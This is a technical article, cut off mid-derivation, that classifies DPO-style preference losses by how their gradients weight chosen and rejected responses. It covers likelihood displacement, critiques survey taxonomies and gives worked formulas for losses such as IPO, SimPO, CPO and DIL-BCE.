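# Classifying preference losses by how their gradients treat chosen and rejected responses

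## Preference losses and the two probabilities they move

A preference loss is a formula for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater judged better, and training should make the model favour that one. The best-known preference loss is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Researchers have since published many variants, but developers of open models still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained at least partly with DPO, although he thinks it leads to a solid model rather than the best one.

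Training a model to favour one response over another changes the probabilities of both. It can raise the probability of the chosen response, or it can reduce both probabilities, the rejected response's faster. The second outcome is common, and the loss is just as low when it happens.

### The log-probability of a response

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below one is extremely small, so researchers use its natural logarithm, the response's log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

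Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a higher one means a more probable response. If the model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of about 0.37, the response's log-probability is about −100. The value means little by itself, partly because every extra token lowers it, but changes in it are easy to interpret. A rise of 1 multiplies the response's probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

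These probabilities depend on the model's parameters θ, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A loss L is a single number, computed from the model's probabilities on some training examples, that training aims to reduce. Its gradient ∇L lists its derivative with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, from θ to θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size.

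The simplest case is supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training. The developers have example responses for the model to imitate, and the loss is the negative log-probability of those responses. The only way to reduce this loss is to make the examples more probable.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Originally, the fine-tuned model wrote both responses and people picked the better one. Newer datasets often don't use human judgments, and sometimes don't use the model's own responses either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the teams behind the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took their chosen responses from a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Following *Towards Disentangled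 Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), we write z_w for the log-probability of the chosen response and z_l for that of the rejected one (w and l stand for winner and loser).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, used as the baseline for measuring change. It is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. If no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the preference dataset.

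### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the ideal solution to this problem has a closed form, and that one can turn the formula around. The reward of a response then equals a constant β times the change in its log-probability since the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a rater prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

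L = −log σ(β·m), where m = (z_w − z_w^ref) − (z_l − z_l^ref).

The superscript "ref" marks the reference model's log-probabilities, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin m, here measured relative to the reference model, is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began minus the change in the rejected one's. The loss shrinks as m grows, and the constant β sets how quickly it shrinks. Before the first step neither log-probability has changed, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair in the dataset.

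The gradient takes two applications of the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). Here u is β·m, and its gradient with respect to the parameters is β(∇z_w − ∇z_l), because the reference model is frozen and its terms are constants. Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β·σ(−β·m)·(∇z_w − ∇z_l).

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the parameters in the direction that would raise z_w and in the direction that would lower z_l, scaling both pushes by the same factor, β·σ(−β·m).

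This shared factor depends only on the margin. When β is 0.1, the factor is 0.05 at the start of training. It rises to 0.088 for a pair with a margin of −20, and falls to 0.012 at +20 and below 0.001 at +50. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

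Sasaki and Sato (2026) measured this concentration in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they summed the logistic part of the factor over training for each of 1,000 pairs. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12 per cent of the total, barely more than an even split would give them. After three passes, the top tenth accounted for 52 per cent. By then the factor had become small for most pairs because their margins had grown. It would have shrunk in the same way whether their chosen responses had become more probable or less.

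### Three paths to the same margin

Suppose the model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −100 before training, and β is 0.1. Here are three possible results of training.

| Path | Chosen (z_w) | Rejected (z_l) | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −95 | −115 | 20 | 0.127 |
| Both down | −110 | −130 | 20 | 0.127 |
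| Both up | −70 | −90 | 20 | 0.127 |

These are very different models. In the first outcome, the chosen response has become about 150 times more probable, and in the second it has become about 22,000 times less probable. In the third, the rejected response has become 22,000 times more probable. The loss is 0.127 in all three, and everything else computed from the margin is also the same, including the shared factor, so the next step will weight the two pushes identically in each case.

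The fourth combination, in which the chosen response's probability falls and the rejected response's rises, narrows the margin and so raises the pair's loss. That leaves three ways for the loss to fall. Chen and colleagues treat the first as the desirable one and define it slightly more broadly than the table does. In their definition, the rejected response's probability falls and the chosen response's rises or stays the same.

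It may seem odd that the chosen response can fall at all, given that the gradient contains a push to raise it. But the two pushes act on the same parameters. The push against the rejected response also moves the chosen one, and sometimes moves it further than the chosen response's own push does. What the mathematics does guarantee is the difference. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small step on a single pair. To a first approximation, the margin changes by

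η·β·σ(−β·m)·‖∇z_w − ∇z_l‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step never narrows the margin of the pair it trains on. The step may still lower z_w or raise z_l.

The problem persists even if training runs to the very end. The DPO loss approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit. Since log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, this requires the rejected log-probability to fall without limit but does not constrain the chosen one. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the global optima of DPO can therefore include models that give almost no probability to any chosen response in the training set. The paper also proves that, in a toy model that ignores word order, DPO training on two responses of equal length steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. The proof does not carry over to real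 language models, but it does show that training can lead to these bad optima.

Real training runs show both of the less desirable outcomes, in which the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rise together or fall together. Yuan and colleagues plotted the two during training on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. In one run both rose, especially towards the end, and in another both fell, while the margin widened in each. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on dialogues that Anthropic collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Standard DPO lowered the chosen responses' log-probability by 11.90 and the rejected ones' by 26.35. The margin grew by 14.45, which counts as success under the loss, even though a fall of 11.90 makes a response roughly 150,000 times less probable. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the outputs that were already most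 probable under the model rose by 5.85.

As Yuan and colleagues point out, which of these paths counts as a failure depends on what the pairs are for. If the rejected responses are unsafe, a run that makes them more probable has failed. If the chosen responses are demonstrations by people or by a stronger model, their probability should rise, or at least not fall. If both responses are samples from a model still in training, as in early work on human feedback, it is not obvious how either probability should change.

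### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) names and defines likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. When training reduces a preference loss, likelihood displacement has occurred if the mean log-probability of the chosen responses over the training pairs is lower than before training. It has occurred for a particular pair if that pair's chosen log-probability fell.

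Requiring the loss to fall distinguishes displacement from failed training. Because the condition uses the mean, a run can count as displaced even when most chosen responses gained probability, if a minority lost a great deal. The condition doesn't mention rejected responses, but for a single pair under DPO, if the loss fell and the chosen response lost probability, the rejected response must have lost proportionally more. The definition also concerns training pairs, whereas the curves of Yuan and colleagues and the figures of Mouiche and Bahi come from held-out pairs, so they illustrate displacement without strictly meeting the definition. Whether a displaced model behaves any worse depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

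The drop in the chosen responses' probability was known before it had a name. *From r to Q* (2024) describes it as well observed and attributes it to the practice of fine-tuning on the chosen responses first. After such fine-tuning, the chosen responses resemble typical output of the reference model. Any model that differs from the reference must, on average, give the reference's output a lower log-probability than the reference does. So when preference training changes the model, the log-probability of the chosen responses should be expected to fall. This probably explains part of the drop seen in practice, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues found similar drops in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage.

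It also leaves out the choice of loss, which matters. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, separately with DPO and with a newer loss called DIL-BCE. Both losses widened the margin, but they moved the chosen and rejected probabilities differently. A developer who watches only the loss and the margin would not notice this difference. What property should we classify preference losses by to predict how training will move the two probabilities?

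## How surveys sort preference losses

Researchers published dozens of DPO variants within about two years, and most surveys of preference losses classify them to help readers find the relevant ones. Their categories therefore tend to follow the data a loss needs, the problem it addresses or the part of DPO it changes, rather than how its gradient treats chosen and rejected responses.

### The main taxonomies

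The oldest division separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning. Gao and colleagues call it the traditional one on *Towards a unified view of preference learning for LLMs*, the web page of their 2024 survey. Methods that train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning belong to the first group, and methods like DPO belong to the second. The division does little to distinguish the variants of DPO from one another, since almost all of them are in the second group too.

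*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the variants by research question instead. The current version covers work up to September 2025 and has seven questions. The first is why anyone would use DPO rather than the older procedure with a separate reward model. The others are how well DPO's implicit reward generalizes, what different kinds of feedback do, how to set β and the reference model, whether to collect new data during training, how models earn high reward without doing what people wanted (reward hacking), and how much general ability models lose in preference training (the alignment tax). A summary table lists each loss under one question. SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length, appears under reward hacking because writing longer answers is the best-known way to hack a reward.

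In March 2025, Liu, Fang and colleagues published a second survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. They thought the existing taxonomies were inadequate. They found those of Gao and colleagues and of Winata and colleagues too simple, with broad categories that hid technical differences. Wang and colleagues had used reinforcement learning, reward modelling, feedback and optimization as dimensions, which overlap, since reinforcement learning is itself a kind of optimization. Liu and colleagues granted that the research questions used by Xiao and colleagues help to identify problems, but objected that these questions break up the connections between methods.

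Their own taxonomy has four branches:

- Data strategy covers the quality of the preference data, the form of the feedback (a score for one response, a comparison of two or a ranking of several) and its granularity, from single tokens to whole turns of a conversation.
- Learning framework covers how the data arrive, whether fixed in advance, generated during training or requested selectively from annotators. It also covers training for several objectives at once and self-play, in which a model learns from its own outputs.
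- Constraint mechanism covers the reference model, the measure of how far the trained model has drifted from it, and safety constraints.
- Model property covers shifts between the training data and the model's outputs, a bias towards long answers, falling likelihoods and the alignment tax.

Liu and colleagues say all four branches derive from components of the DPO loss. This is true of much of the taxonomy, but not of the last branch, because a bias towards long answers is a behaviour of the trained model and corresponds to no term in the DPO formula. That branch groups papers by problem, much as Xiao and colleagues did.

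*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reduces the field to three axes. The preference model is the assumed link between rewards and people's choices, such as the Bradley–Terry model used in DPO. Regularization is whatever keeps the trained model close to its starting point, often a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Data distribution mainly concerns whether training uses a fixed dataset (offline) or responses the model generates as it learns (online).

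They place seven methods on these axes. DPO combines Bradley–Terry, an implicit KL penalty and offline data. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. It differs from DPO only in its preference model, which is borrowed from the psychology of gains and losses. SimPO keeps Bradley–Terry but replaces the KL penalty with a target margin. The only two online methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

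### Remedies for one failure under many headings

In their survey, Liu and colleagues list "likelihood collapse" as a heading under model property. They use the term, also called likelihood displacement, for an unintended fall in the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses. A developer who notices that chosen responses are losing probability and wants a loss that prevents it would naturally start under this heading.

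The heading covers several remedies. DPOP, short for DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that keeps the chosen log-probability high. Flex-DPO adjusts the balance between the gradients of the two responses. Meta's Llama developers added a term to DPO that directly rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response. At least four other losses with a similar safeguard are missing from the list.

| Loss | Safeguard for the chosen response | Place in the taxonomy of Liu and colleagues |
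| --- | --- | --- |
| DPOP | Penalty that keeps its log-probability high | Model property: likelihood collapse |
| Cal-DPO | Calibration term that stops its likelihood from falling | Data strategy: point-wise feedback |
| Iterative RPO | Chosen-likelihood term | Data strategy: sentence-level granularity; learning framework: online learning |
| CPO | Chosen-likelihood term | Learning framework: offline learning; constraint mechanism: reference-free |
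| ORPO | Chosen-likelihood term | Learning framework: offline learning; constraint mechanism: reference-free |
| IPO | None | Data strategy: pair-wise feedback |

Each placement makes sense on its own. Cal-DPO trains the implicit reward of each response to match a true reward, so it treats responses individually as well as in pairs. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization, one of three unrelated methods in the survey with those initials) uses no reference model. Iterative RPO generates new pairs of correct and incorrect answers in each round of training. The survey classifies each loss by the one or two features that seem most distinctive, and for these losses those features often did not include the treatment of the chosen response.

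Iterative RPO is the hardest to find. Liu and colleagues list it as IRPO under sentence-level granularity and as Iterative RPO under online learning, but don't mention its chosen-likelihood term in either place. Under likelihood collapse, it appears only as a citation in the sentence about Llama.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tackles displacement by changing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so it would fall under constraint mechanism. The penalty depends on a function f of the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability under the reference model. The paper proves that f can mitigate displacement only if its minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more. This condition may not be sufficient, and the proof concerns the ideal solution rather than the course of training.

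Xiao and colleagues sort papers by research question, which also separates the remedies. Under feedback, they discuss the falling likelihood of chosen responses and recommend adding a chosen-likelihood term, as CPO and Iterative RPO do. But their summary table lists CPO under the reference model and Iterative RPO under online training. They also place Yan and colleagues' diagnosis, a severe imbalance between the gradients of chosen and rejected responses, under implicit rewards, but put the same study's remedy, a smaller weight on rejected responses that are already improbable, under reward hacking.

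The categories also group losses that treat the chosen response differently. Among Liu and colleagues' reference-free losses, CPO and ORPO have a chosen-likelihood term and SimPO does not. IPO appears under the pair-wise feedback heading with NPO, a method for making models forget unwanted material, which lowers the probability of undesirable responses and uses no chosen response. APO has two versions. APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, while APO-down lowers both, the rejected one's more. Liu and colleagues list both among the strategies against likelihood collapse, although APO-down lowers the chosen response's probability by design.

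### What a classification is for

Scattering remedies across categories is a flaw only if the classification was meant to group them. Listing a paper in two places does no harm when the purpose is to help readers find literature, and a heading for reference-free losses helps readers who want to save memory by dropping the reference model.

Surveys written for other readers use other categories. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for signal processing engineers, organizes the algorithms by the structure of the available data. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), written for people who document and oversee AI systems, argues against sorting by training mechanism alone, because this would group learning from human preferences with learning from tasks that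 a program can check. Both may use reinforcement learning, but an auditor of preference data has to look for biased or unrepresentative annotators, while an auditor of checkable tasks has to check that the program marks answers correctly.

A classification can also help a developer choose a method. Raheja and Pochhi include a guide to this choice, with SimPO as the default for most practitioners who have moderate computing power and reasonable data. Results in Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, give some reason for caution. Li sorted 20 losses, including DPO, by their main modification to the DPO formula, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each loss under identical conditions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, none of the 19 alternatives did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse, with 38.2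 per cent correct against DPO's 49.8. With seven billion parameters, however, SimPO scored 85.8 per cent and DPO 83.9, and SimPO was the best of the five methods Li tried at that size.

Liu and colleagues' own benchmarks show a similar reversal. Among nine preference losses, ORPO had the highest average score when training began from the base Mistral-7B model and the lowest when it began from the instruction-tuned version. If rankings depend this much on the model, the name of a modification is a poor guide to which loss will score best.

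These comparisons measured accuracy on tests, though, and not the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

Predicting how training will move the two probabilities is a separate purpose, and a more demanding one. A classification that serves it should pass three tests:

1. It separates losses that behave differently.
2. It joins losses that behave alike.
3. It commits itself before the run, so that a developer can work out a loss's class, and what the class implies, from the formula and the training settings.

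A scheme can easily pass one or two of these tests without passing them all. If every loss has its own class, the scheme separates all the losses, but we can't use experience with DPO to predict how a new loss will behave. If all losses share a single class, the scheme can't distinguish between them. A scheme with two classes, "losses that displaced the chosen responses" and "losses that did not", passes the first two tests, but we can assign a loss to a class only after training, too late for a prediction to be useful. Liu and colleagues' heading for likelihood collapse has some of this weakness, since it groups papers by an observed symptom they discuss.

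SPIN, a self-play method, illustrates the second test. It takes a human-written answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, with the model's previous version as the reference. In its usual form, its loss is the same function of the two log-probabilities as DPO's. Zeng and colleagues discuss SPIN under learning from demonstrations and DPO under learning from preferences, while Liu and colleagues put SPIN under self-play. Both choices make sense for a reader deciding what data to collect. But for the same pair, reference model and value of β, the two losses have the same gradients, so any difference in the outcome must come from something else, such as the kind of pairs they train on. A predictive classification of losses should therefore group SPIN with DPO.

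### The 2026 survey's claim to predict

In these surveys, only Raheja and Pochhi explicitly claim that their taxonomy can predict failures. They write that it is "not merely organizational—it is *predictive*", because particular combinations of design choices produce particular failures. In form, this meets the third test, because a developer knows the preference model, the regularization and the source of the data before training starts.

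The paper applies the claim to three failures: likelihood displacement, length hacking (a model learns to write longer answers because length earns reward), and mode collapse (its answers lose their variety). The introduction gives a cause for each, but the later section on failure modes gives a different list.

| Failure | Cause in the introduction | Cause in the section on failure modes | Suggested remedy |
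| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length hacking | Reward-model bias together with insufficient regularization | Reward-model bias | Length normalization |
| Mode collapse | Overly strong KL penalties | Weak regularization | Stronger KL penalty |
| Likelihood displacement | Limitations of offline data | Asymmetry in DPO's gradient | IPO, regularization |

For length hacking, the two accounts nearly agree. The introduction requires a second condition, insufficient regularization, which the later section leaves out.

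The introduction implies that weakening the KL penalty would help prevent mode collapse, while the later section implies that strengthening it would. Both could be right at different extremes, but Raheja and Pochhi don't say what counts as too weak or too strong, so a collapse at any setting would fit one account or the other. Elsewhere they support the later section by citing a theorem that, with no KL penalty, maximizing reward puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response.

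The survey's two explanations of displacement conflict over IPO. If offline data is the cause, as the introduction says, then DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO should all be at risk, since the survey classes all five as offline, and the two online methods should be safer. The section on failure modes instead attributes displacement to DPO's gradient and recommends IPO as part of the remedy.

Raheja and Pochhi explain the asymmetry by arguing that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the rejected response whenever the chosen response is more probable, so training lowers the rejected response's likelihood faster than it raises the chosen one's. They state this for log-probabilities, but that conflicts with the DPO gradient, which scales both responses' log-probability terms by the same factor. The difference in sensitivity does hold for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves.

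The taxonomy classifies losses by preference model, form of regularization and data distribution. Its table of the seven methods has no column for how strongly a loss pushes on each response, so this explanation doesn't come from the taxonomy.

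## Sorting losses by their weights on chosen and rejected responses

Raheja and Pochhi's table has no column for how strongly each loss weights the chosen and rejected responses in its gradient. A developer can calculate these weights before training by applying the chain rule once to the loss formula.

### The chosen weight and the rejected weight

Take any loss L that depends on the model only through z_w and z_l, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The chain rule gives

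−∇L = d_w·∇z_w − d_l·∇z_l, where d_w = −∂L/∂z_w and d_l = ∂L/∂z_l.

The left side is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. On the right, the gradients ∇z_w and ∇z_l depend on the model and the pair, but not on the loss. The loss contributes only the chosen weight d_w and the rejected weight d_l, which Chen and colleagues call incentive coefficients. The weights are defined so that both are ordinarily positive, which means the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and a negative weight reverses the push on its response.

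For DPO, both weights equal β·σ(−β·m), the shared factor in its gradient. *AdaDPO* (2026) describes DPO as balanced by construction in this sense.

### From one coefficient to two

Work before this classification also compared training methods by the number that multiplies the gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a language model for mathematics and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, puts six methods into one formula. Each method's update is an average over tokens of a "gradient coefficient" times the gradient of the token's log-probability.

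Supervised fine-tuning has a coefficient of 1 everywhere. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, has 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, the coefficient is an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. GRPO's coefficient depends mainly on how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same question, so it can be negative. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO outperformed the online version of rejection sampling in its experiments, and credits the varying coefficients.

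*DeepSeekMath* uses a single DPO coefficient for both responses, but their weights differ when their lengths do, because the paper divides each response's log-probability by its length. The original DPO loss does not do this. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the chosen weight is twice the rejected weight.

A preference pair needs two coefficients, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, because the balance between them matters as well as their size. Reinforcement-learning researchers still compare methods by single coefficients. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps the coefficients of GRPO and several related methods, and finds regions where the coefficient is zero and the model learns nothing from a sample.

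Yuan and colleagues supplied the second one. They wrote preference losses in a general margin form:

L = −[f(h_w(z_w) − h_l(z_l)) + Λ(z_w)].

Here h_w and h_l transform the two log-probabilities, for example by dividing them by length, and f turns their difference into a score. Λ is an optional extra that depends on the chosen response alone, such as a chosen-likelihood term. Writing u for the difference inside f, the weights are

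d_w = f′(u)·h_w′(z_w) + Λ′(z_w) and d_l = f′(u)·h_l′(z_l).

The factor f′(u) appears in both weights and usually depends on both responses, in which case a change in either response alters both weights. Λ affects only the weight on the chosen response.

Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to losses with a separate term for each response:

L = ℓ_w(Δ_w) + ℓ_l(Δ_l), with weights d_w = −ℓ_w′(Δ_w) and d_l = ℓ_l′(Δ_l).

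Δ_w is the chosen response's log-probability minus its value under the reference model, z_w − z_w^ref, and Δ_l is the same difference for the rejected response. In these losses, each weight depends only on its own response. Chen and colleagues call such losses disentangled, and call losses entangled when both weights depend on a shared margin.

The names are a little misleading, because "disentangled" describes the weights, not the responses. With either kind of loss, the gradient term that lowers the probability of the rejected response also changes the probability of the chosen one.

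### Five losses worked through

**DPO** weights the chosen and rejected responses equally, so the ratio of the weights is always 1. With β at 0.1, both weights are 0.05 at a margin of 0 and 0.012 at a margin of 20.

**IPO** replaces DPO's logistic curve with a square. Its loss is (m − τ)², where the target margin τ is 1/(2β), so

d_w = d_l = 2(τ − m).

With the same β, the target is 5 and both weights start at 10. They reach zero when the margin reaches 5 and are negative beyond that. A pair with a margin of 20 has weights of −30, so the loss pushes its chosen response down and its rejected response up until the margin falls back to 5.

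**SimPO** has the loss −log σ(s − γ), where s = β·z_w/n_w − β·z_l/n_l, n_w and n_l are the lengths of the two responses in tokens, and γ is a target margin. Differentiating gives

d_w = (β/n_w)·σ(γ − s) and d_l = (β/n_l)·σ(γ − s).

In SimPO, the logistic factor cancels from the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight, leaving n_l/n_w, the rejected length divided by the chosen length. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the ratio is 2 throughout training. If the lengths are swapped, the ratio is 0.5, so the rejected response gets the larger weight.

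**CPO** has the loss −log σ(β·m₀) − λ·z_w, where m₀ = z_w − z_l is the plain margin and λ is the coefficient of the chosen-likelihood term. The weights are

d_w = β·σ(−β·m₀) + λ and d_l = β·σ(−β·m₀).

If CPO uses a β of 0.1 and a λ of 1, and the two responses are equally probable, the weights are 1.05 on the chosen response and 0.05 on the rejected one, a ratio of 21. At a margin of 20 the ratio rises to 85, because the part shared by both weights shrinks while λ stays fixed. The ratio cannot fall below 11 with these settings, because the shared part never exceeds β. For pairs that the model has already learned to rank, CPO is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

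**DIL-BCE** comes from a family of losses derived from imitation learning, and BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. It treats each response as a separate classification problem, with the loss log(1 + e^(−Δ_w)) + log(1 + e^(Δ_l)). The weights are

d_w = σ(−Δ_w) and d_l = σ(Δ_l).

Both weights start at 0.5. The rejected weight approaches zero as the rejected response falls, reaching 0.007 after a fall of 5 and 0.00005 after a fall of 10.

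The difference from DPO (with β at 0.1) is clearest on the three paths to a margin of 20 described earlier.

| Path | Δ_w | Δ_l | Both DPO weights | DIL-BCE chosen weight | DIL-BCE rejected weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +5 | −15 | 0.012 | 0.007 | below 0.000001 |
| Both down | −10 | −30 | 0.012 | nearly 1 | below 0.000001 |
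| Both up | +30 | +10 | 0.012 | below 0.000001 | nearly 1 |

DIL-BCE's weights depend on whether each response's probability has risen or fallen, while DPO's depend only on the gap between the two changes. When the chosen response's probability has risen and the rejected one's has fallen, both DIL-BCE weights are almost zero. When both probabilities have fallen, nearly all the weight is on raising the chosen one, and when both have risen, it is on lowering the rejected one.

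### Twelve losses compared

The same calculation works for the other common losses. In the table below, H is 1 while a pair fails to meet its target and 0 once it does. For SLiC-HF, the chosen response's log-probability must exceed the rejected one's by at least γ. For RRHF, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must be at least as high as the rejected one's. P is 1 when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model and 0 otherwise. The function σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) peaks at u = 0, and k is KTO's reference point, which separates gains from losses. The expression inside DPOP's logistic function is v.

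| Loss | Chosen weight d_w | Rejected weight d_l | Weight ratio | Weights tied together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | β·σ(−βm) | the same | 1 | Yes |
| R-DPO | β·σ(−βm − α(n_w − n_l)) | the same | 1 | Yes |
| IPO | 2(τ − m) | the same | 1 | Yes |
| SimPO | (β/n_w)·σ(γ − s) | (β/n_l)·σ(γ − s) | n_l/n_w | Yes |
| CPO | β·σ(−βm₀) + λ | β·σ(−βm₀) | Above 1 and growing with the margin | Yes |
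| SLiC-HF | H + λ | H | 1 + λ until the target | Yes |
| RRHF | H/n_w + λ | H/n_l | n_l/n_w + λ·n_l until the target | Yes |
| DPOP | (β + λP)·σ(−v) | β·σ(−v) | 1, or 1 + λ/β if the chosen response has fallen | Yes |
| SPPO | 2(τ − Δ_w) | 2(τ + Δ_l) | 1 at the start | No |
| KTO | λ_w·β·σ′(βΔ_w − k) | λ_l·β·σ′(βΔ_l − k) | λ_w/λ_l at the start | No |
| DDRO | 1 | e^(Δ_l)/(2 − e^(Δ_l)) | 1 at the start | No |
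| DIL-BCE | σ(−Δ_w) | σ(Δ_l) | 1 at the start | No |

R-DPO corrects DPO for the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, but Yuan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give this correction opposite signs. The table uses Chen and colleagues' sign, which reduces the weights when the chosen response is longer and so discourages the model from learning that longer is better. The chosen and rejected responses have equal weights under either sign.

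The disagreement about RRHF is more serious because Chen and colleagues leave out the loss's division by response length. With λ at 1, a chosen response of length 100 and a rejected response of length 200, the chosen weight is 2 times the rejected weight in their formula and 202 times in Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues' entries for IPO, SPPO and KTO contain sign errors that would reverse parts of those losses' gradients, so anyone using their table should rederive these rows.

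Three properties of the weights distinguish the losses: their ratio, whether they are tied together, and how each one changes during training.

A pure-margin loss depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference, so the ratio of its chosen weight to its rejected weight is 1. The pure-margin losses in the table are DPO, R-DPO and IPO. Adding a chosen-likelihood term raises the ratio, and so does a longer rejected response if the loss divides by length. DPOP has a ratio of 1 until the probability of the chosen response drops below its starting value, when the ratio jumps.

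To test whether the weights are tied together, we can differentiate the chosen weight with respect to z_l. If the derivative is zero everywhere, the chosen weight doesn't depend on the rejected response. For a smooth loss, the rejected weight needs no separate check, because ∂d_w/∂z_l and ∂d_l/∂z_w are the same second derivative of L with opposite signs. Either each weight depends on the other response or neither does, so a loss can't be disentangled on one side only.

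The ratio and the tie between the weights don't describe how the weights change during training, which differs widely among losses. DPO's weights shrink smoothly and never reach zero. In SLiC-HF and RRHF, the rejected weight drops abruptly to zero when the pair meets its target, leaving only the chosen-likelihood term. IPO's weights change sign, and SPPO's can too.

The disentangled losses differ most in how they weight a chosen response that has lost probability. DIL-BCE's chosen weight rises towards 1, twice its starting value, while DDRO's stays at 1. KTO's shrinks because it is proportional to σ′, which decreases on both sides of its peak. With β at 0.1 and the reference point at zero, a chosen response whose log-probability has fallen by 50 has less than 3 per cent of its original weight.

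Chen and colleagues give the weights for two more members of the DIL family. In DIL-UKL, the chosen weight is always 1. In DIL-LSIF, it is e^(Δ_w), which shrinks as the chosen response becomes less likely and grows without limit as it becomes more likely. The three DIL losses share a derivation and are all disentangled, but their chosen weights respond differently when the chosen response becomes less likely.

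DDRO's weight on the rejected response is 1 at the start of training and nearly zero after the response's probability has fallen a lot. Unusually, the weight becomes infinite if that probability doubles, and the loss is undefined beyond that point.

The formula mostly determines these properties. For DPO and SimPO, a developer knows each pair's ratio at every step before the run begins. For CPO and the disentangled losses, the formula gives the starting ratio and a rule for how it changes, but its later values depend on how the two log-probabilities change during training, which is what we wanted to predict.

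### Why pure-margin losses push in the same direction

The simplest consequence of the weights concerns the pure-margin losses. Write such a loss as L = g(m), where g is any smooth function. The derivative of m is 1 with respect to z_w and −1 with respect to z_l, so both weights equal −g′(m). Therefore

−∇L = −g′(m)·(∇z_w − ∇z_l).

The vector in brackets does not depend on g, so for one pair at the same parameters, any two pure-margin losses with positive weights produce updates that point in the same direction and differ only in length. With β at 0.1, the weight at the first step is 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO, so IPO's step is 200 times as long. Dividing IPO's step size by 200 would make the two steps identical.

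It follows that these losses also agree on what happens to the chosen response. To a first approximation, a step with weight d changes z_w by

η·d·(‖∇z_w‖² − ⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩),

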